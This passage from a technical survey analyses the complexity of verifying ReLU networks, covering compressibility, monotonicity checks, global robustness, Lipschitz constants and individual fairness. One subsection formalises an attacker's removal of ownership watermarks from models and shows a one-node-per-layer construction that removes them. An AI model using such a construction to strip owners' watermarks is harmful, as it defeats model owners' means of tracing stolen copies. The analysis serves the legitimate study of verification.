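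The complexity depends on what the new network has to match:

| Requirement | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Agree with a Boolean circuit on all 0/1 inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with at most four nodes |
| Stay within 1 of a ReLU network on the unit cube | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with no hidden nodes |
| Agree with a ReLU network on all real inputs, with at most three nodes | DP-complete |
| The same, with the maximum number of nodes part of the input | DP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |

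These node counts include the output node. DP contains the problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. The problem is in DP because, for any fixed number of nodes, polynomially many test inputs are enough to distinguish all candidates that compute different functions. A suitable network exists exactly when some candidate matches the target on all the tests and no candidate that does so differs from the target elsewhere.

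The problem in the last row is the closest to deciding whether a smaller equivalent network exists, and Myrisiotis leaves open whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Completeness also remains unproved for Wurm's necessity and minimality questions.

### Networks close to a compressible one

A network is losslessly compressible if one with fewer hidden nodes computes exactly the same function. With one hidden layer of tanh nodes, this is easy to detect. Nodes with the same incoming weights and bias can merge, as in

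3·tanh(2x + 1) + 4·tanh(2x + 1) = 7·tanh(2x + 1).

Two nodes can also merge if their incoming weights and biases are negatives of each other. A node is unnecessary if it is constant or has zero outgoing weight.

Trained weights rarely match exactly, so *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) considers whether small changes to the weights would make a network losslessly compressible. A network's proximate rank is the smallest number of hidden nodes that lossless compression can leave after each weight and bias is changed by at most ε. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given bound is NP-complete.

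Suppose three nodes have the same bias and incoming weights 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and each weight can change by at most ε = 0.05. The middle node can merge with either neighbour, but all three cannot merge because the outer weights are 0.16 apart and can move only 0.10 closer. With many nodes and several weights per node, merging them into the fewest groups becomes a clustering problem.

### Removing a watermark

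The owner of a model can train it to give chosen outputs on a few unusual key inputs, and later use these outputs to identify stolen copies. Wurm's 2026 paper formalises the attacker's problem. Given a network N, a set A of normal inputs, keys outside A and a size limit s, is there a network with at most s nodes that agrees with N on every input in A but gives a different output on at least one key?

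The size limit is essential, because a slightly larger network can always remove the watermark. A key k outside A violates at least one of the inequalities that define A, say a·x ≤ b. Adding max(0, a·x − b) to an output changes it at k but not on A, and takes at most one extra node per hidden layer.

With a size limit, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, again assuming the new network's weights have polynomial bit length. Wurm conjectures that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and suggests proving this by adapting Umans's proof for DNF formulas.

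The violation gadget gives a weaker lower bound. For a formula with at least two clauses, let

N(x) = G(x) + max(0, x₁ − 1),

let A be the unit cube, choose a key with x₁ = 2, and allow no hidden nodes in the new network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the zero network agrees with N on A and outputs 0 at the key, where N outputs at least 1. If the formula is satisfiable, N is 0 near the all-½ input but reaches 1 elsewhere in the cube, so no network without hidden nodes can match it. Watermark removal is therefore coNP-hard.

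An equivalence checker can show that one proposed network fails to preserve the original's behavior on A. But certifying that nobody can remove the watermark within the size limit would require ruling out every network of that size.

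## How hard is it to check that a network is monotone?

Checking monotonicity is coNP-complete, like checking equivalence, but it is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Engineers can avoid the check by using a design that is monotone whatever its weights, though this limits what the network can express.

### Monotone in what order?

Suppose a lender's risk score depends on x₁, the share of an applicant's income that goes on debt repayments, and x₂, the share of their credit limit already in use. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the score is

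S(x) = 3x₁ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Here x₁ equals max(0, x₁), so S is a network with three hidden nodes. The score S must not fall when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. For applicants with x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 1, S equals x₁, so the requirement holds. But for x₂ = 0.5, S falls from 1.5 at x₁ = 0.5 to 1 at x₁ = 1, so the network is not monotone in x₁.

A specification often names several features and requires that the output not fall when one or more of them rise and the rest stay fixed. If the domain is a box, this is the same as monotonicity in each named feature separately, because one can raise the features one at a time without leaving the box. On other domains it can be a stronger condition. For example, if the only permitted inputs have x₁ = x₂, no two of them differ in just one coordinate. The function −x₁ − x₂ is then monotone in each feature separately, even though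 it falls when both rise.

Even on a box, checking one person's features separately is not enough to show that a network is monotone. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. For one person, the score rose with each of the four monotone features when the other features were held at that person's values, but lowering several of the four together also raised the score.

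The most general version uses a matrix A and requires that

for all x, x′ with Ax ≤ Ax′: N(x) ≤ N(x′),

where the inequality between Ax and Ax′ holds in every row. Monotonicity in one coordinate is the case where one row compares that coordinate and two rows for each of the others force them to be equal. Other matrices express trade-offs. If x₁ is an applicant's monthly repayments and x₂ their monthly income, a lender might require that risk not fall when repayments rise by at least as much as income. The two rows are x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₁ − x₂ ≤ x₁′ − x₂′. The score x₁ − 2x₂ rises with repayments and falls with income, as one would expect, but it breaks this rule. If both amounts rise by 100, it drops by 100.

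### The hardness proof

Monotonicity is in coNP because a violation has an activation pattern as its certificate. For hardness, Wurm's 2026 paper adds one input t and one node to the violation gadget G, which is zero everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise reaches 1:

H(z, t) = max(0, G(z) − t), with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The question is whether H is monotone in t.

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, G(z) = 0 for every z, so H(z, t) = max(0, −t) = 0 on the whole domain. A constant function is monotone.
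- If the formula is satisfiable, some z has G(z) = 1. There H falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so H is not monotone.

The construction needs the restriction on t because, for negative t, the output max(0, −t) would fall as t increases even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Replacing t with max(0, t) inside H makes the restriction unnecessary.

Allowing small drops does not make the worst case easier, because the same network H either never falls or falls by 1. Requiring monotonicity in every input does not make it easier either, because H is monotone in every input if it is constant, and otherwise it is still not monotone in t.

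### Rules extracted from networks

The first complexity classification of this problem came from research on rule extraction, the attempt to summarise a network in simple statements about its behaviour. Some extraction methods produce statements such as "if x₁ is big and x₂ is small, the output is big". Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, interprets these as monotonicity rules under a general order Ax ≤ Ax′ and proves that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies such a rule is coNP-complete.

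The paper gives one version of such a rule for output values, as above, and another for decisions. The decision version requires that if the network puts x in class i and Ax ≤ Ax′, it also puts x′ in class i. This version can hold when the output version fails. For example, if the lender refuses everyone with S(x) ≥ 1, a larger x₁ never turns a refusal into an approval, because S stays at or above 1 wherever it decreases. With a threshold of 1.2, the decision version fails too, because the lender refuses the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) but approves the one at (1, 0.5).

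A score is monotone exactly when the decision is monotone for every threshold. Wurm uses this to reduce checking the score to checking the decision. The reduction makes the threshold an extra input, which the network copies to a second output. The order on inputs requires both runs to use the same threshold.

The published hardness proof gives only one direction, that an unsatisfiable formula produces a constant network, which satisfies every monotonicity condition. Taking A to be the zero matrix completes the proof. Every pair then satisfies Ax ≤ Ax′, so only constant networks are monotone, and a satisfiable formula produces a network that is not constant. The network H gives a hardness proof for a more natural order, in which a single coordinate increases.

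Wurm also considers sets of rules without a given network. A set is consistent if some network satisfies all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. How hard these properties are to check depends on the kind of rule. The table below includes interval rules, which require inputs in certain ranges to give outputs in certain ranges.

| Question | Monotonicity rules | Interval rules |
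|---|---|---|
| Does a given network obey the rule? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a set of rules consistent? | in P | coNP-hard |
| Is a set of rules exhaustive? | in P | coNP-hard |

The two results in P are trivial because every constant function obeys every monotonicity rule, so a set of monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. This no longer holds once the set also contains interval rules. For example, a network that outputs 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1 cannot be monotonically increasing in x.

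### The sign of the slope

A second way to check monotonicity needs only one copy of the network. Within each activation region the network is affine, and the coefficient of xᵢ is its slope in that direction. Since the output is continuous, the network is monotone in xᵢ on a polyhedron with an interior exactly when this coefficient is at least 0 in every full-dimensional region there. For the lender's network, the regions are again the four triangles between the diagonals of the square:

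| Region | S(x) there | Slope in x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 3x₁ | 3 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 | 1 |
| x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ | −1 |

Only the last region breaks monotonicity. It touches the edges x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 at single points, so a test along those edges would miss it. Raising the coefficient of x₁ in S from 3 to 4 adds 1 to every slope and makes the network monotone.

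Working with one copy avoids the much larger number of combined activation patterns that two copies allow. The method also works for a general order, where the slopes in each region must be a combination of the rows of A with non-negative coefficients. In the example with repayments and income, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and the score x₁ − 2x₂ has slopes (1, −2). The only combination that gives these slopes is −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, so the test fails.

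The slope test can be too strict for features that take only whole-number values, such as the number of previous convictions. A score that dips between 1 and 2 but is higher at 2 than at 1 fails the test, although no real person has between 1 and 2 convictions.

### From a mixed-integer program to later tools

Liu and colleagues turned the slope test into a mixed-integer program for networks with one hidden layer. Each node gets a 0/1 variable z that records whether it is active, and the program looks for the smallest slope. For the lender's network, it minimises

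3 − 2z₁ − 2z₂

subject to

z₁ − 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ z₁ and z₂ − 1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ z₂.

If z₁ = 1, the first line of inequalities forces x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and if z₁ = 0, it forces x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Similarly, z₂ = 1 forces x₁ ≥ x₂, and z₂ = 0 forces x₁ ≤ x₂. The minimum is −1, reached when z₁ = z₂ = 1, for example at x = (0.9, 0.5).

If the minimum slope is non-negative, the network is monotone, but a network can also be monotone when the computed minimum is negative. For example, the network 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x) equals max(0, x), which is monotone. At x = 0, the constraints allow the first node to be inactive and the second active, which gives a slope of −1. This pattern is possible only at that one point, so the network never has that slope on any region. A checker can avoid such false alarms by requiring a pattern to hold on a region with an interior.

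The training method built around this check penalises negative slopes at randomly sampled inputs, then runs the mixed-integer program. If the network fails, the method multiplies the penalty by ten and retrains. Checking 100 hidden nodes took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine. Some of the resulting networks were monotone in ways that individual weights don't show. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone feature to the output had a negative product of weights.

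Deeper networks are harder to encode because their slopes contain products of the 0/1 variables. Liu and colleagues' direct encoding needs a new variable for every path, or 8,000 for three hidden layers of 20 nodes, so they instead split a deep network into blocks with one hidden layer each and required every block to be monotone. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two blocks that each reverse the order fail it but together form a monotone network.

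A year later, *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) described an exact method for networks of any depth. It starts in one region, uses linear programs to find the neighbouring regions, and continues until it has checked the slope in all of them. In the paper's example, a network with 20 hidden nodes divides a square into only 91 regions. A smaller box inside the square overlaps five of them, and the network slopes the wrong way in one of the five. The method also helps with repairs by showing where monotonicity fails, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of nodes.

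For a fixed number of inputs and hidden layers, the region-listing algorithm of Froese and colleagues can be used to check monotonicity in polynomial time. For smooth networks, *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses balls instead of regions. A bound on how fast the slope changes guarantees that the slope stays positive throughout each ball.

### One hidden layer is already hard

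There seems to be no published proof that checking monotonicity is hard for networks with one hidden layer, but the clique network from the section on exact equivalence gives a proof. Froese and colleagues use a similar construction to show that computing a network's steepest slope is hard.

The clique network f has one input variable for each of k colours, a group of vertex spikes for each colour and a group of edge spikes for each pair of colours. All T = k + k(k − 1)/2 groups can be positive at the same input vector only if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour.

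Now add a new input y to every existing input and define

K(x, y) = (8T − 4)·y − f(x₁ + y, …, x_k + y).

A vertex spike rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases by ⅛, so its slope in y is 8. An edge spike rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of two inputs increases by ¼. That sum increases twice as fast as y, so the slope in y is again 8. No group contributes more than 8 to the slope.

If there is a clique, all T groups increase with y just below the corresponding input, so the slope of f in y is 8T there and the slope of K is −4. If there is no clique, in every region at least one group is zero, so the slope of f is at most 8(T − 1) and the slope of K is at least 4. K is therefore monotone in y exactly when there is no clique. The term with y adds two ReLU nodes to K's single hidden layer.

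With three colours and vertices numbered 1, 2 and 4, T is 6 and the coefficient of y is 44. Suppose all three edges exist and x = (1, 2, 4). At y = −⅛ every spike is zero, so K = −5.5. At y = 0 every spike reaches 1, so K falls to −6. If one edge is missing, the slope of f is at most 40, so K always rises.

Since finding such a clique is NP-hard, checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, whereas checking equivalence is in P. The equivalence test can examine each hyperplane separately because it only has to check whether the slope changes there. Froese and colleagues show that convexity is easy to check with one hidden layer for the same reason. Monotonicity depends on the slope itself, which is the sum of the contributions of all active nodes, so its lowest value depends on which combinations of nodes can be active.

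### Networks that are monotone by construction

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to make every weight non-negative. If only some features need to be monotone, the first-layer weights on the other features can have any sign. Checking the guarantee then takes a single pass through the weights.

However, such a ReLU network is convex in its monotone inputs, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains, so it cannot represent a score that rises and then levels off, such as min(x, 1) for x between 0 and 2. A convex function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2 is at most ½ at x = 1, where the target is 1. Even if the network may err at every point, its largest error is at least ¼, however many nodes it has.

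Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) solved this by adding activation functions that are increasing but not convex. For example, a network can use min(0, z) to compute min(x, 1) as 1 + min(0, x − 1), with a positive weight on x. Their networks can approximate any continuous monotone function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) extends such guarantees beyond bounded activation functions. The Max-Monotone Networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) take the minimum of several branches. Each branch computes a maximum of affine functions with non-negative weights and passes it through a monotone subnetwork. These networks can approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube whose partial derivatives are bounded.

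Restricting the weights can also mean that a network needs more layers. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that for every n, there is a function of n inputs that needs n hidden layers in a ReLU network with non-negative weights but only two in a general ReLU network.

### Repairing violations, and what accuracy costs

Counterexample-guided training keeps an ordinary architecture. A solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, and training continues with corrected versions of them until violations become rare. COMET, by Sivaraman and colleagues (2020), can also guarantee monotone predictions, even if N is not monotone, by replacing N(x) with the largest output among all inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others. For the applicant at (1, 0.5), this would raise the lender's score from 1 to 1.5.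 But every prediction then requires a search, which is NP-hard when there are many monotone features.

The results below compare a recent design from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) with two types of network from Liu and colleagues, networks with non-negative weights and certified networks. The recent design learns a function of one variable for each connection and is monotone for all parameter values.

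| Dataset | Non-negative weights | Trained, then certified | Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (accuracy) | 67.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Loan Defaulter (accuracy) | 65.1% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Chest X-ray (accuracy) | 64.7% | 66.3% | 68.7% |
| Blog Feedback (error, lower is better) | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.154 |

In 2020, networks certified after training were more accurate than networks with non-negative weights, though only slightly on the loan data. Newer designs appear to offer both accuracy and a built-in guarantee on these datasets. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network is not clearly the best of them, since another design that is monotone by construction reaches 70.1% accuracy on the chest X-rays.

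Small differences in accuracy in the table mean little. The COMPAS test set in the 2020 experiments had 1,235 people, so chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The table compares ways of enforcing monotonicity, but it has no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

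## How hard is it to verify robustness over the entire input domain?

Checking that small input changes never cause large output changes is coNP-complete, and hard even for networks with one hidden layer. For classification, the obvious definition of global robustness rules out almost every classifier that predicts more than one class, so researchers have proposed several weaker definitions, which guarantee different things.

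### The boundary problem

The obvious definition extends local robustness to every input:

for all x, x′ in A with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: the class of N(x) is the class of N(x′).

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 10x and 10 − 10x chooses class 1 when x is above ½ and class 2 when x is below ½. It gives 0.499 and 0.501 different classes, so it is not globally robust for ε = 0.002, and closer pairs around ½ rule out every smaller positive ε.

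The same happens on any convex domain, such as a box. A straight line from an input in one class to an input in another can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The class must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the property. So if every input has exactly one class, only a classifier that assigns the same class to every input can satisfy the property. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, make the same observation about image classifiers.

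The value of ε therefore makes no difference on such a domain, but checking the property is still coNP-complete. If G is the violation gadget, a network with outputs ½ and G(x) chooses class 1 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The class can vary across gaps in the domain that are wider than ε. For example, if a feature takes only the values 0 and 1 and ε is less than 1, the definition never compares inputs that differ in that feature, so the class can depend on it. The class still cannot depend on any continuous feature.

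Ties are another way out. Wurm's 2024 paper gives an artificial example with one real input, which a network with four hidden nodes can compute (one line of the published formula needs correcting):

f₁(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x + ½) + max(0, x − ½) − max(0, x − 1),  f₂(x) = 1 − f₁(x).

Both outputs are ½ for every x from −½ to ½. Only class 2 wins to the left of this interval, and only class 1 to the right. If a tie counts for both classes, all inputs within ½ of any input have a class in common. A larger radius fails at x = 0, because the neighbourhood then contains inputs from both sides of the interval. The paper gives the radius as 1, which is correct for pairs of inputs but not for whole neighbourhoods. Wurm doubts that ordinary training produces such functions, because the outputs must tie exactly across an interval.

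### Limiting the change in the output

The ε-δ version from the first section requires that outputs differ by at most δ whenever inputs differ by at most ε, without reference to classes. This suits a controller, such as the cruise control system that Fukuda and colleagues describe, where a slightly different acceleration does no harm.

For a classifier, this property does not measure whether the decision is stable. Consider a network with outputs 10x and 10 − 10x. With ε = 0.01, each output changes by at most 0.1, so the network passes for δ = 0.1 although its class changes at x = ½. Multiplying both outputs by 1,000 makes it fail for the same δ without changing any decision. If a network does satisfy the property, a change of at most ε cannot alter the class of an input whose winning output leads every other by more than 2δ.

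A global Lipschitz bound limits the change in proportion to the distance:

for all x, x′ in A: ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A bound L gives ε-δ robustness with δ = Lε for every ε at once. The converse fails. The function

max(0, 100x) − max(0, 100x − 0.1)

never changes by more than 0.1, so it passes for δ = 0.1 whatever ε is, but its Lipschitz constant is 100. The constant depends only on the steepest place in the domain, even if no realistic input lies there.

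### Exempting uncertain inputs

Another approach accepts that the class must change somewhere and requires the network to be unsure there. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set a threshold κ for the softmax confidence and require that

for all x, x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i: if N(x) has confidence above κ, then N(x) and N(x′) have the same class.

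In the example with outputs 10x and 10 − 10x, let ε = 0.1. An input whose class can change lies within 0.1 of the boundary, where the winning output leads by at most 2, so its confidence is at most about 88%. The property therefore holds for κ = 0.9 and fails for κ = 0.8.

On a small network trained on the German Credit dataset, Athavale and colleagues found violations for thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the lead itself and look for the smallest lead that guarantees robustness, which is 2 in the example. Their definition also covers changes other than small perturbations, such as brightening an image or blacking out a square. A designer can allow some misclassifications and forbid others, for example by letting the network mistake a dog for a cat but not for a truck.

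The guarantee does not cover inputs for which the network's confidence is below the threshold, so a network can pass if its confidence never reaches the threshold. Dividing the outputs in the example by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but keeps confidence below 53%, so the network passes for κ = 0.6.

The 2024 definition can also be too strict, because it counts a violation when a confident answer turns into a low-confidence answer for another class. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore compare only pairs in which both answers are confident. In the example, two inputs 0.1 apart on opposite sides of the boundary cannot both have a lead above 1, so a threshold of 74% is enough. This version makes sense if a person reviews the low-confidence cases. Otherwise, an attacker could still turn a confident correct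 answer into a low-confidence wrong one.

A classifier can also refuse to answer near a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an abstaining class for this purpose. Suppose output i has a Lipschitz constant of at most Kᵢ, and class j has the largest output at x. The classifier answers j only if

N(x)ⱼ > N(x)ᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε for every i ≠ j,

and abstains otherwise. Within distance ε, output j can fall by at most Kⱼε and output i can rise by at most Kᵢε, so j stays ahead. If the classifier answers on two inputs within ε of each other, it therefore gives the same class on both.

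This guarantee holds by construction, without a search for violations, but the classifier may abstain often. In the example both constants are 10, so with ε = 0.1 it abstains for x between 0.4 and 0.6. If the available bounds on these constants were 20, it would abstain between 0.3 and 0.7, although abstaining is unnecessary in half of that range.

### Restricting the property to realistic inputs

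All these definitions apply equally to photographs and images of random noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there is generally no formal description of meaningful inputs, which would be needed to restrict the definitions to them. A proof over all inputs also covers the meaningful ones, but a violation may involve an image that no camera would produce.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) uses a generative model to describe the inputs. For each class c, a network G_c turns random noise z into an image of that class. A classifier is robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over z, it assigns class c to G_c(z′) for every z′ within ε of z. (Here δ is a probability, not an output difference.) The boundary problem is less severe because the generator specifies the correct class and δ allows for ambiguous images.

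The definition changes the noise instead of the image. Two nearby noise vectors usually produce similar images, but the images may differ by more than ε, and many small changes to an image give images that the generator cannot produce. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generator. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four were unrecognisable or misidentified, so even an ideal classifier should not be expected to label all 100 correctly.

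The results can depend heavily on the choice of generator. In a simpler test without changes to the noise, one classifier scored 99.8% on the standard test set and 99.4% on generated digits, but 93.8% on digits from a generator also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of images gave similar results, so the kind of training data seems to matter more than the particular sample.

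Fijalkow and Gupta propose estimating the probability by sampling and checking each sample for local robustness. About 10,000 samples give a precision of one percentage point. The result is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove robustness for every input.

### Proof for the ε-δ version

The activation-pattern certificate puts ε-δ robustness in coNP. To prove hardness, Wurm's 2024 paper uses a clause-counting network, and the later CNF network M works similarly. For a formula with m clauses, M is 0 when every input is ½. It reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise. The reduction sets δ = m − ½ and puts no limit on the distance between the two inputs.

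- If the formula is satisfiable, the outputs at a satisfying assignment and at the all-½ input differ by m, so the property fails.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, every output lies between 0 and m − 1, so the property holds.

The proof does not need an unlimited radius. In the maximum norm, the all-½ input is ½ away from every 0/1 input, so ε = ½ is enough. For any other positive ε, replacing M(x) by M(x/(2ε)) turns the all-½ input into the all-ε input and the 0/1 inputs into inputs with coordinates 0 or 2ε, which are exactly ε away from it. Similarly, multiplying the output by a constant covers every positive δ. The problem is therefore coNP-complete for every fixed positive ε and δ, and restricting the inputs to the box from 0 to 2ε does not make it easier.

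With ε = 0.01, the network for the three-clause formula in the section on exact equivalence outputs 0 at (0.01, 0.01) and 3 at (0.02, 0.02). These outputs differ by 3, so the network is not robust for δ = 2.5. The four-clause formula is unsatisfiable, so its network never exceeds 3 and is robust for δ = 3.5.

For the sum norm or the Euclidean norm, replacing x by nx/(2ε), where n is the number of inputs, brings the same points within ε of each other. ε-δ robustness of a single score is also in coNP for these norms, so it is coNP-complete for them.

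As with ε-equivalence, even estimating the largest output change to within a fixed factor is hard. If we use G instead of M, the largest change within distance ½ is either 0 or 1.

The clique network shows that global robustness, like monotonicity, is already hard to verify with one hidden layer, a depth at which equivalence is easy. Its output is 0 when every input is −1, reaches T = k + k(k − 1)/2 at some input if the graph has the required clique, and otherwise never exceeds T − 1. With δ = T − ½ and a radius at least as large as the distance between those two inputs, the network is robust exactly when there is no clique. In the example with three colours and vertices numbered 1, 2 and 4, δ is 5.5 and a radius of 5 is enough.

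The confidence-based versions are hard as well. For a positive number c, let a network have the outputs

c and 2c·G(x/(2ε)).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network always chooses class 1. If it is satisfiable, the network chooses class 1 at the all-ε input and class 2 at a satisfying assignment, each with a lead of c. For any confidence threshold below 100%, a large enough c puts the confidence of both choices above it, so verification is coNP-hard under both the original and the symmetric definition. If confidence is measured by the lead, the conditions are linear and the problem is coNP-complete. With softmax and more than two classes, the exponentials again prevent the usual proof that the problem is in coNP.

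### Proof for the Lipschitz version

Wurm's 2024 paper also states that checking a global Lipschitz bound is coNP-hard, but the published proof does not work. The proof uses the clause-counting network with L = 2m − 1 and assumes that the output grows at a constant rate from the all-½ input to the surface of the cube, but the growth can slow down on the way because each clause's value cannot exceed 1.

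Near the all-½ input, the network is too steep to meet the bound, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For any truth assignment, either it or its opposite makes at least half of the formula's 3m literals true, counting repetitions. Suppose every coordinate moves from ½ by a small amount t, up if that assignment makes its variable true and down otherwise. Each true literal adds 2t to its clause, so the output rises by at least 3mt, which is more than the (2m − 1)t that the bound allows.

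The violation gadget from Wurm's 2026 paper repairs the proof, although the paper does not mention this. If the formula is unsatisfiable, G is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, G rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of ½, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2. Checking whether the constant is at most 1 therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

Checking a global Lipschitz bound in the maximum norm is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a violation has a certificate. The bound L is violated if some output of N(x) exceeds the same output of N(x′) by more than L·‖x − x′‖∞. Equivalently, the excess is greater than both L·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and L·(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) for every i, which gives 2n linear inequalities. An activation pattern for both copies of the network, together with the index of the output, is therefore a certificate.

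### Computing the Lipschitz constant

On a convex domain with an interior, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is its steepest slope in any activation region. The slope depends on the norm used for the inputs. If the inputs have coefficients c₁, …, cₙ in a region, the slope there is |c₁| + … + |cₙ| for the maximum norm, √(c₁² + … + cₙ²) for the Euclidean norm, and the largest |cᵢ| for the sum norm.

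An upper bound is easy to compute by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, since a ReLU node never increases a difference. In the maximum norm, the bound for a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering one of its nodes. For the two-node network from the first section, this gives 2·2 = 4, while the true constant is 2. Such bounds are enough for an abstaining classifier, but a looser bound makes it abstain more often.

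Recent work has shown how hard it is to do better:

| Networks | Norm for the inputs | Complexity of the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | any p-norm | NP-hard to compute |
| One hidden layer, convex | sum norm | polynomial time |
| One hidden layer, convex | maximum norm | fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs |
| One hidden layer, convex | Euclidean norm | NP-hard and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs |
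| Two or more hidden layers | any p-norm | NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor |
| One input, growing depth | absolute value | NP-hard to approximate within a ratio below 22/21 |

Froese and colleagues proved the first row, extending a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman for the Euclidean norm. They showed that the problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so having few inputs makes it easy only if that number is fixed. They also proved the two easier cases for convex networks.

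A small convex network shows why the norm matters:

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁) + max(0, 2x₂) + max(0, −2x₁).

Its steepest region has the coefficients (3, 2), so its constant is 3 in the sum norm, about 3.61 in the Euclidean norm and 5 in the maximum norm. For the sum norm, one can treat each input separately and add up its positive weights, then its negative ones. For the maximum norm, one can try each of the 2ⁿ sign combinations for the coefficients, since every node's best contribution is easy to find once the signs are fixed.

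Several groups independently settled the Euclidean case in 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider sums of nodes max(0, a·x) without biases. The Lipschitz constant of such a sum is the length of the longest vector that can be obtained by adding some of the weight vectors a. In the example, the weight vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the longest sum is (3, 2).

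Every selection is allowed, even though some sets of nodes cannot be active together, because the selection with the longest sum v always corresponds to a real region. The sum would get longer if we added a missing vector that points partly in the direction of v, or removed a selected vector that points partly against it. The selected nodes are therefore the ones active at x = v, apart from nodes that contribute nothing there.

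Choosing these vectors is NP-hard even though the network is convex, because convexity makes it easy to find the network's minimum, but this problem requires maximising a length. For a fixed number of inputs, one can list all regions in polynomial time. For any fixed accuracy, approximation algorithms run in time polynomial in the network's size, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of inputs. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless W[1]-hard problems have fixed-parameter algorithms, no deterministic method runs in time polynomial in both the network's size and the inverse of the permitted error, even if the bound may include a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

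A single input does not help if the network is deep. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) builds its hard networks from the tent function

max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times in a row produces 2ⁿ linear pieces with only a few nodes per layer, which is one piece for every truth assignment to n variables. The reduction starts from the problem of satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible.

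Exact methods exist despite these results. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the integer program LipMIP computes the constant exactly for the sum and maximum norms. A common shortcut is to compute slopes by the chain rule at many inputs and take the largest. This can miss the steepest region, and according to the review it can also give wrong slopes at kinks, where software has to choose a derivative for max(0, z) at z = 0. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has slope 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the chain rule gives 2 if the software sets that derivative to 1, and 0 if it sets it to 0.

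## How hard is it to certify that a classifier is fair to individuals?

Researchers define fairness to individuals in three main ways: a classifier should ignore protected attributes such as race or sex, treat similar people similarly, or give each person the decision they would have received as a member of another group. Checking a ReLU network against the simplest formal version of each definition is coNP-complete. Group fairness, which compares approval rates across groups, is harder to check exactly because it requires counting approvals, but it is often easier to estimate.

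### One lender, four definitions

Suppose a lender knows an applicant's income score x and their group t, which is 0 or 1. A network with two hidden nodes gives the probability of approval:

p(x) = max(0, 2x − ½) − max(0, 2x − 3/2).

This is 0 up to x = ¼, then rises steadily to 1 at x = ¾. We assume earning capacity u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, but employer discrimination lowers the income score in group 1 by 0.2, so x = u − 0.2t.

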